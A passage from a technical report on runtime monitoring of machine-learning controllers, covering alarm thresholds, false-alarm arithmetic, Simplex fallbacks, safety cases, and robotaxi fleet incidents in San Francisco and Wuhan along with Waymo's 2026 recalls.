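Outputs alone did better each time, and adding the internal state gave no statistically clear improvement. The path error comparison may favour the outputs, since the error is calculated from the planned path. The road boundary comparison is fairer because the monitor does not receive the boundary's position, and outputs still did better there.

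Operators who buy a closed system may be able to build a good monitor without the vendor's cooperation. The audit covers only two models, fairly simple monitors and recorded trips, so a more elaborate monitor might still benefit from access to the model's internals. A vendor that claims such a benefit should show the same comparison.

A high AUROC can also come from a trivial cue, such as whether the vehicle is turning. For errors in the direction of travel, the outputs-only monitor scored 0.922, but the driving command alone scored 0.795 because these errors are much more common in turns than on straight roads. Within sharp curves, every monitor performed close to chance. The van's route file already shows where the turns are, so its operator should ask for separate scores for bends and straight roads.

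Advani and colleagues also tested how well the novelty of VAD's image features predicted a failed plan, this time counting collisions as failures too. The AUROCs were 0.500 and 0.526, little or no better than chance. A detector that recognises a new city may therefore be of little use for predicting a planner's mistakes there.

### Three monitors on the same images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) ran three monitors on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the software was designed for. The second compared simple image statistics, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, with their range in the training images. The third compared the model's internal features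 with those from its correct detections.

The software was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how many errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Good images rejected (% of all images) | Errors caught by random rejection (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|
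| ODD limits | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting the same share at random would have caught almost as many. Only the internal-features monitor was clearly better than chance. The comparison slightly undervalues the ODD check, which is meant to enforce the stated conditions even where the software is right.

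The ranking changed when the team corrupted the images. With the heaviest noise, the software was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the internal-features monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The image-statistics monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. That may be right for a van in thick fog, but in light fog the same monitor rejected about 41% of the images the software got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many images for safety-critical use.

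### Slow drift in a plant

A plant's readings tend to rise and fall together, so an unusual combination can matter more than one unusual value. Engineers track this with a control chart, which plots a statistic against limits that normal operation rarely crosses. *Learning, fast and slow* (2025) uses Hotelling's T²:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x holds the current readings, μ their normal averages, and Σ their normal variances and covariances. Suppose two dryer temperatures normally have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations high, T² is about 4. If one is two high and the other two low, T² is 80, although neither reading is more extreme than before. With a 99% limit of about 9, only the second case triggers an alarm.

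*OperAItor* (2026) describes a monitor for a simulated chemical plant that tracks the controller's outputs as well as the process measurements. When the dryer's steam pipe has scale in it, the PID controller holds the temperature steady, so the problem shows only in the valve position. The monitor confirms a fault when a statistic exceeds its limit in three consecutive samples, taken 30 seconds apart. Its baseline for normal operation comes from about 25 hours of simulated data. In a real plant, a monitor with so short a baseline would probably raise false alarms in the first cold week.

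A running average can reveal a drift too small to show in single readings:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}.

When an exponentially weighted moving average gives each new reading a weight of λ = 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.23 times that of a single reading. A limit of three standard deviations for the average therefore equals 0.69 standard deviations of a single reading. If a thermometer starts reading one standard deviation too high, the average can be expected to cross its limit after about 12 readings, while each single reading has only about a 2% chance of crossing its own three-standard-deviation limit.

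*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) applies this kind of averaging to the errors of a model of 3D printing. Averaging errors can detect concept shift, such as wetter limestone in a kiln with no moisture sensor, but only once someone has measured the true result. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days in a process plant. Meanwhile, the controller keeps acting on biased estimates.

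### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from normal runs alone. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses it for a two-armed robot. The team takes normal runs that it kept out of training and notes the highest smoothed score in each. In the standard version, for n runs and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

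k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the van has recorded 99 normal trips and the target false-alarm rate is 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new normal trip's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, and five of those positions are above the threshold.

A threshold can't be set from too few runs. Five runs and a 10% target give k = 6, but there are only five scores. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports this problem with a real robot. A 10% target requires at least nine runs, and a 5% target requires at least 19.

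The 5% refers to whole trips, so a van that makes 40 normal trips a day could average up to two false alarms a day. The guarantee does not cover missed failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that it applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions.

The guarantee requires that the new trips be exchangeable with the calibration trips, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. *Foundational World Models* lists wear, sensor drift, operators' behaviour and a changed environment as things that break this condition. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a guarantee of this type, the error rate can rise from α to at most α + ρ if the new conditions differ from the old by a total variation distance ρ. Lu and colleagues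 found a difference of at least 33% between two regions. If a threshold were calibrated in one of those regions and used in the other, a 5% limit on the error rate would weaken to no better than 38%. The actual rate could be far lower, but the calibration would no longer guarantee it.

Updating the alarm threshold during operation helps reduce false alarms. In simulated tests with a robot arm, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* found false-alarm rates of 8.2% to 23.2% with a fixed threshold, and 8.2% to 8.9% with one that the software kept updating. When several things drifted at once, the false-alarm rate was still 19% to 37% with the updated threshold.

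The software updated the threshold only after successful runs. In one set of tests, updating it after every run cut false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures instead of 94%, because high scores from failed runs had raised the threshold. An operator therefore has to confirm that a run went well before using it to update the threshold.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one minute in 1,000 is hazardous, and a monitor catches 90% of hazardous minutes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the formula for the share of alarms that are right:

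p · TPR / [p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR] = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995) ≈ 1.8%,

where p is the share of hazardous minutes, TPR the share of them that the monitor catches, and FPR the false-alarm rate. In 100,000 minutes there are 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, or a false alarm about every 20 minutes. People who receive that many soon stop paying attention.

The AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common hazards are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes the same calculation for a monitor of software agents that catches 63% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs. About a quarter of its alarms are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are if 1% of runs fail.

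A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the example there are about 55 false alarms for each correct one, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile if avoiding one hazard does more good than 55 needless responses do harm. Slowing down for a minute probably meets that test, but stopping in a live traffic lane may not.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms are tolerable when simulated robot arms stop and restart after each alarm. Even if a detector recognised every failure immediately, needless restarts would waste more time than it saved once the false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0–3.3%. A simple monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5% did worse than never intervening. But a failure in these tests meant only that the arm ran out of time, and a plant where a failure can injure someone could accept many more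 false alarms.

### A second check or a graded response

A second monitor with the same error rates changes the numbers considerably, provided that the two make their errors independently.

| Arrangement | Hazardous minutes caught, of 100 | False alarms in 99,900 safe minutes | Alarms that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8 |
| Both must alarm | 81 | 250 | 24 |
| Either may alarm | 99 | 9,740 | 1.0 |
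| Both must alarm, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81 | 2,498 | 3.1 |

Requiring both alarms to go off cuts false alarms by 95% but raises the number of missed hazards from 10 to 19. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found a similar trade-off with one check on a robot's camera observations and another on its planned actions. Requiring both checks to flag a failure caught 91% of failures, while accepting a flag from either caught all of them but very often gave false alarms.

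The last row of the table shows how much it matters that checks fail independently. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen tend to fail together, so pairing a camera check with a rain gauge works better than pairing it with another camera.

Requiring an alarm to persist also removes brief false alarms. In half an hour of normal simulated driving, a filter of this kind in *LSRE* (2025) reduced false alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%. The drive had no hazards, so this test does not show how many real warnings the filter would delay or suppress.

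With a graded response, a weak alarm triggers only a mild reaction. Suppose the monitor also has a higher threshold that catches 60% of hazardous minutes with 0.1% false alarms. In 100,000 minutes, the van would slow down in about 5,100 and stop in about 160 of those, and 60 of the stops would be in hazardous minutes. Aher's healthy, degraded and critical ranges serve the same purpose. The reaction still has to suit the hazard, since slowing down does little to protect a van that is about to enter deep water.

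### Harmless surprises and familiar-looking dangers

Hodge and colleagues warn against equating unfamiliar conditions with unsafe ones. A field of sunflowers may look unlike anything in the van's training images without affecting its driving, while black ice can look like an ordinary wet road. A monitor that measures distance from the training data may therefore raise an alarm for the sunflowers but not for the ice.

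*PaSBench-Video* (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could warn of danger while watching video. In everyday scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a correct first warning for 56.2% of hazards and raised false alarms in 22.7% of safe clips. In driving scenes, it gave a correct first warning for only 6.2% of hazards and raised false alarms in 81.9% of safe clips. Most of its failures in driving scenes were warnings given too early. According to the researchers, this is because merging cars and crossing pedestrians look almost the same before a collision as in routine traffic, so only their movement over time shows the danger. Newer models may do better, but a monitor that judges single images would have the same difficulty.

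*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a monitor should intervene only when a perception error is hazardous, and tests this approach for a stopped car ahead. The monitor would not need to intervene if, for example, a vehicle failed to detect a car parked behind a hedge. This reduces needless interventions, but someone must decide beforehand which errors are hazardous, which is hardest for conditions nobody expected.

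A monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions can raise false alarms in scenes the controller handles well and miss failures in scenes that look ordinary. An operator can measure both problems by including both kinds of scene in the test recordings. If the recordings contain only failures in unfamiliar conditions and successes in familiar ones, a monitor that detects only unfamiliarity will appear to detect danger.

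### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through the part about an automated truck leaving its ODD. The developer has to show that the truck reads the conditions correctly, recognises when they are outside the ODD, and then carries out a safe manoeuvre. Tests of the monitor support only the first two claims. The third needs separate evidence, because a vehicle can detect a hazard and still respond unsafely, as when a robotaxi detected floodwater and drove on.

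Hodge and colleagues want requirements that developers can measure, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of "a robust detector". For the van, developers might claim that this software version detected mud on the lens within two seconds in 36 of 40 test trips, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 76–97%, so the safety case should not rely on 90%, and the result covers only mud.

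The developer also cannot simply multiply failure rates, because the controller and monitor may fail for the same reason. If the controller fails on one trip in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of failures in testing, multiplying gives one unnoticed failure in 10,000 trips. That estimate is too low if glare that hides a pedestrian from the controller also hides the pedestrian from the monitor, so that the monitor misses far more than 10% of failures in service. *CUBICS* (2026) adds that most monitors report only whether a limit has been broken, which gives no probability for this calculation.

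Researchers also disagree about whether a safety case should depend on learned monitors. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from its method because they would themselves need training, assurance and an operational design domain. Simple rules avoid this problem but cannot recognise a flooded road in a camera image. The sensible compromise is to base the safety case's main claims on explicit limits and independent sensors, and to credit a learned monitor only with the detection rate it has shown on local recordings. After a software update, the operator has to measure that rate again, because both the controller's errors and the monitor's scores may have changed.

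## Stopping, handing over and calling for human help

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, the machine needs a response that is safer than carrying on. A vehicle has six such responses, listed here from mildest to most disruptive.

| Response | What it requires | When it is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Enough distance to the hazard | Deep water ahead, or fast traffic close behind |
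| Take another route | A current map and a turning before the hazard | The same problem covers the whole district |
| Switch to a backup controller | A simpler controller that can cope with the present situation | The backup reads the same faulty sensor |
| Request remote assistance | A working link, a free assistant and a safe place to wait | Many vehicles send requests at once |
| Pull over | A free kerb or firm verge within reach | Narrow roads, or sensors too poor to find the edge |
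| Stop in the lane | Working brakes | Junctions, tunnels, blind bends, railway crossings |

A vehicle doesn't have to try these in order. If the delivery van detects water across the road 40 metres ahead, it should stop at once, then look for another route. If its camera lens is slowly getting dirty, it can slow down and pull over at the next lay-by. Requesting remote assistance differs from the other responses because the vehicle also has to do something while it waits for the answer.

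### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex arrangement is a way of deciding when to switch to a backup controller. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could run new control software on a working machine without having to trust it. It combines the new controller, a backup controller simple enough to analyse thoroughly, and a small decision module that selects which command reaches the machine. The cycle repeats many times a second:

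1. Both controllers calculate a command from the latest readings.
2. The decision module calculates the worst state the machine could reach if the learned controller stayed in charge until the next check.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the learned controller's command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over.
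5. The learned controller gets control back only when the machine is well clear of the limit.

The module has to switch while the backup can still prevent the accident, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Suppose the van is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and its backup controller can only brake. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the van by 5 m/s². The module checks every tenth of a second, and in the worst case the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check. By then the van has covered 1.5 m and reached 15.2 m/s, so it needs a clear road of

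1.5 + 15.2 × 0.5 + 15.2² / (2 × 5) ≈ 32 m.

The backup has to take over before the van has only 20 m of clear road left, because by then it can no longer stop the van in time. Likewise, in the simulated reactor, where the reaction runs away at about 365 K, the switch has to happen while the cooling can still remove heat faster than the reaction produces it, perhaps several degrees below that temperature.

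The decision module can protect against conditions that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't have to identify why the learned controller is going wrong. But it needs some local data. If wet gravel limits braking to 2.5 m/s², the van needs 55 m of clear road, and a module set for dry asphalt would switch 23 m too late. A team can measure braking on gravel in an afternoon, which is far easier than collecting training data for every kind of gravel road.

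The arrangement fails if the module's information is wrong. If the lidar misses a tractor, the module overestimates the clear distance and lets the van drive on. The arrangement also needs a safe backup. A PID controller can hold many plants steady for hours, but a backup that can only brake leaves the van standing in cross-traffic if it takes over in the middle of a busy junction.

### When stopping is dangerous

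A Level 4 vehicle that cannot continue its trip has to reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stop. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, has pressed for four years to add a minimum level of safety to this concept. Without one, a company could argue that stopping in a lane of moving traffic qualifies. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith accepts a vehicle as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better classification. Level 3 requires a standby driver, which a driverless taxi does not have.

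Stopping can be more dangerous than driving on. A vehicle on a railway crossing, in rising water or in a smoke-filled tunnel needs to get out. A vehicle that stops just beyond the crest of a hill may cause a rear-end collision, and stopped vehicles could block an evacuation route after an earthquake.

The number of stopped vehicles matters too. Rodney Brooks, the founder of iRobot, points out in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that drivers will go around a single stalled car, but that a few together are a more serious problem. A company that assesses each stop by itself will miss the problem caused by several cars stopping together.

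The operator can mark these places in the route file and forbid the van to enter one unless it can leave without help. At a railway crossing, the van would wait until there was room for it on the far side. Before a 6 km valley with no mobile signal and nowhere to pull over, it would check its sensors at the last lay-by and stay there if anything was doubtful.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

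On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, about 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune. Traffic lights there went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and takes its turn.

In some cases, the software requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the car normally proceeds once it has the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution early on, when its fleet was much smaller.

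Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

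The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe trouble earlier in the day. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. A stopped Waymo caused a 40-minute delay for an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a building fire. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting more than two and a half hours in total. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call.

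The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes that some categories, such as blocked buses and trams, are badly undercounted because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The blackout would have jammed the streets even without driverless cars, and the city acknowledges that it cannot easily separate the two effects.

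Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these were ordinary traffic delays. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED and SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, both refer to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, which averaged about two per car.

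Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had been at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. The software therefore handled most dark signals correctly, but the cars still blocked ambulances.

### Koopman's and Smith's criticisms

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. In his view, Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

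The city's records support him. A fire crew had moved a car more than three hours before the suspension, and dispatchers had been calling since about 3 pm. By mid-afternoon Waymo knew that signals were dark and that its own buildings had no power. That seems reason enough to stop accepting new trips, even though most trips were still going well and one badly placed car does not look like a fleet-wide problem. His distinction between software and management is less convincing, because the software determines when a car sends a request, and Waymo has since changed it.

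Within days of the outage, Smith offered several possible explanations. The mobile network might have failed, or the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Waymo might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when it had more than it could handle, which could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam means freeing the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

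Waymo's later account fits the explanation that there were too many requests. The network may also have contributed. Soon after the event, a company spokesperson said the outage had affected local connectivity, which delayed some confirmations, but the January filing mentions only the volume of requests. Nobody outside the company can say how much each factor mattered.

Waymo says it now has an alert for sudden increases in dark-signal requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. At a hearing in March, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents, trained hotline staff and created a way to prioritise problems. They would not say how many people they had added or how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic. They also would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages to the driving software.

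The hotline had already failed in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message. A California law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds.

Sending fewer requests shortens the queue, but each confirmation was also a safety check. The cars presumably sent requests at the more difficult junctions, so thousands of crossings, many made without a request, are weak evidence about those junctions. Before removing a check, an operator should look up how often its assistants answered "no". If they almost never did, it can probably drop the check. But if they answered "no" to even 1% of 2,000 requests an hour, they would have been preventing 20 unsafe crossings an hour.

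### How many assistants a fleet needs

Suppose that 800 cars each meet a dark signal every five minutes, which makes 160 encounters a minute. An assistant needs one minute to answer a request. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones:

- If 2% of encounters lead to a request, there are 3.2 requests a minute, which keep about 3 assistants busy.
- If 20% do, there are 32 a minute, which need 32 assistants.

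If 32 requests arrive each minute and 20 assistants clear one each, the queue grows by 12 a minute, or 720 an hour. With the same number of cars, a tenfold increase in how often the software sends requests has overwhelmed a comfortably staffed centre.

The queue's growth slows as more cars wait, because a waiting car meets no new signals. Growth stops when 500 cars are still driving, since they make 500 / 5 × 20% = 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer. The other 300 cars are then waiting at junctions, for about 15 minutes each time. If congestion makes each request take 90 seconds, the 20 assistants can answer only about 13 a minute, and about 470 cars end up waiting.

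The operator could park 300 cars before the queue forms. The same number would still be driving, but the 300 stopped cars would be at the kerb instead of in junctions. The operator could also change the software so that fewer than 12.5% of encounters lead to a request, which is the most that 20 assistants can handle with the whole fleet on the road.

Even on a normal day, a centre needs more staff than the average workload suggests, because requests come in bunches. If requests arrive at random, at an average of 3.2 per minute, and each takes a minute on average, about 60% of them will have to wait at a centre with four assistants, compared with about 13% at a centre with six.

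In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They covered some 3,000 cars, or about 43 each, and half of the assistants worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the city's supervisors objected at the hearing to assistants working so far away. But the typical one-way delay on the link is about 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from US centres, a difference that matters little when a request has already queued for ten minutes.

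More assistants would not make every answer correct either. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies, and all said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office says an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On a Tuesday evening three months later, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours.

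One passenger told reporters that the emergency button connected him to customer service within seconds and that he then simply got out. Another said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he had to phone customer service more than 20 times, 凤凰网 reports. The police reported no injuries (Cheng, 2026, *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*), though a July article on 凤凰网 mentions several rear-end collisions.

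The police said in a preliminary assessment that the cause was a system failure. The evidence points to a lost connection, but no official finding confirms it. An automated message in one car cited a "network issue", and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was the most likely reason so many cars stopped together (Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). The July article on 凤凰网 states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered a programmed stop. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily.

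If the July account is right, more assistants would have helped in San Francisco, where the cars stopped because answers came too slowly. They would not have helped in Wuhan, because they would have had no way to reach the cars. The Wuhan cars were also facing nothing unusual on the road, so the stops themselves created the hazard.

Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan closed on 1 April. At the end of the month, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, preventing companies from adding robotaxis, starting pilot projects or entering new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026), but later coverage is consistent with it. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that authorisations had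 resumed after several months, and Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, that the driving-software company Momenta had obtained a test licence in Shenzhen. Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in August, although customers in one of them waited a long time without getting a car.

China has also issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers remote assistance (TechNode). The June draft required Level 4 systems to manage risks without relying on remote assistants to drive, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). It required a vehicle to respond sensibly by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网. *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that assistants could still help after a collision or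 malfunction. Sidley was already describing a detailed proposal three weeks after the outage, so work on the standard had probably begun before the outage.

Shanghai has stricter staffing rules for test and demonstration vehicles. Since 30 October, it has required one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one per three with special approval. A company must also send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes (*Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, 2026, an online guide compiled with the help of language models). For the 800 cars in the staffing example, one officer per three cars means 267 people. That is more than enough to answer a request at every dark signal, but employing them would be expensive, and they couldn't help if the link failed. If 100 cars stopped at once, reaching them all within 15 minutes would take close to 100 people, unless the cars were near each other.

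The United States has no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want to require additional permits for operators whose fleets pass a certain size (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). This makes sense because a rule that worked for a small fleet caused the backlog in San Francisco. The city has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and service area.

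### Designing fallbacks for a whole fleet

**Operators should plan for simultaneous requests.** An operator should staff for the worst plausible hour, based on the share of vehicles that would request help in a blackout or flood rather than on an ordinary day. It also needs a rule for which requests to answer first. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one standing at a quiet kerb, and in a jam the car at the front has to move before those behind it. The line for first responders needs its own staff, because the same event increases both their calls and the requests from vehicles.

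**Vehicles should be able to act safely without a link.** A car that was driving normally when it lost contact can usually continue to a parking place stored in its map, and should stop in the lane only if it has another fault. It shouldn't continue for long, since nobody can recall it or tell it about a closed road. The operator can test this on a closed track by switching off the car's modem at awkward moments, such as halfway through a turn.

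The operator should suspend service early, at a limit set in advance. With 20 assistants, it might stop accepting trips when requests for help exceed 10 a minute for five minutes, or as soon as the electricity company reports a large outage. Cars that are already out will still have to cross dark junctions to get home. In San Francisco, incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Cars therefore need nearby parking places that they can reach without passing many signals.

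**Fallbacks should not share a cause of failure.** If remote assistance and the retrieval crew are each unavailable 1% of the time, and half of the assistance failures come from power cuts that also keep the crew from getting through, both are unavailable at least 0.5% of the time, fifty times the figure if their failures were independent. The San Francisco power cut put out the traffic signals, cut power to Waymo's facilities and may have weakened the mobile network. It also raised calls to the fire department by 58%, so the fire department staff who ended up moving some of the cars were already unusually busy.

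An operator can look for such links by listing what each fallback needs, including electricity, a mobile network, cloud servers, staff and a clear road. If every fallback needs the same item, the vehicles need another response that works without it. Koopman suggests mock disaster drills with city officials, which would also test things the list leaves out, such as whether anyone answers the phone.

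## Correcting a failure found in service and showing that it is fixed

After a vehicle has stopped or an operator has suspended service, someone has to find out what went wrong and decide when the machine may run again. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Restrict operation everywhere the same failure could occur.
2. Find the cause, comparing logs of the failures with logs of similar situations that went well.
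3. Change the software, or permanently narrow the conditions in which the system runs.
4. Verify the change on the recorded failures and on cases the developers have not seen.
5. Lift the restriction in stages.
6. Watch for recurrence, having decided beforehand how many new failures will bring the restriction back.

Waymo's 2026 recalls show most of these steps, because the company has to report each recall to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it changes the software or the places where the cars may drive, without bringing them to a garage, and tells the regulator what it did.

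### Flooding: a restriction while the software waits

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. Because the car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly, training it on more images of floods would not have fixed the defect.

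The same day, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to stop all 3,791 vehicles from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall. The interim restriction narrows the operational design domain (ODD) without changing the driving software. An operator can do that within hours and can easily check it by confirming that no car enters an excluded road. But the restriction protects cars only where someone predicted flooding, and a car that meets an unexpected flood still runs the software that failed to stop in April.

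In its May filing, Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy and gave no date for it. The regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the recall on 11 May in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and asked Waymo to check the published details against its own records. When there were floods in San Francisco six months later, Waymo again took cars off the road.

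That storm arrived on 18 November. Waymo had tracked it and reduced its fleet in advance, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident database. It paused the Bay Area service at about 11 am, after one car blocked traffic at Oak and Cole Streets. Another car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that the Oak Street car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes.

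The Oak Street car stopped, as the April car had failed to do, though in a bad place. It is weak evidence about the recall either way, because the recall concerns faster roads. The disabled car could be more informative. If it drove into the water, the April failure also occurs on city streets, and a restriction aimed at higher-speed roads is too narrow.

Five days later, Waymo paused service ahead of heavy rain and king tides (unusually high tides), as it had agreed to do (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing early keeps cars from getting stranded, but it also leaves passengers without a service when many of them would most like a ride. The restriction is therefore a poor substitute for software that stops at deep water.

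### Construction zones, April to June

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began slightly earlier, on 11 April, when a car in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. According to American Bazaar (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving in the city until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

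On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, one couple said their car sped through the zone with police behind it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The April restriction turned out to be too narrow. It covered only Phoenix, and the measures that ended it dealt with the kind of freeway closure the cars had missed there. Cars running the same software in California encountered cones instead of ramp signs. Limiting the restriction to Phoenix was understandable because all six failures had happened there, but an operator choosing what to restrict should also consider which other sites have closed lanes.

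Waymo gives two causes for the May entries in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The system failed to recognise the construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, promised improvements only in general terms. The version of 2 July lists what the new software does:

- It recognises construction zones better.
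- It gives them more suitable priority over other hazards.
- It slows the car when the car may already be in one.
- It responds better to emergency vehicles, when the car may be in a construction zone.

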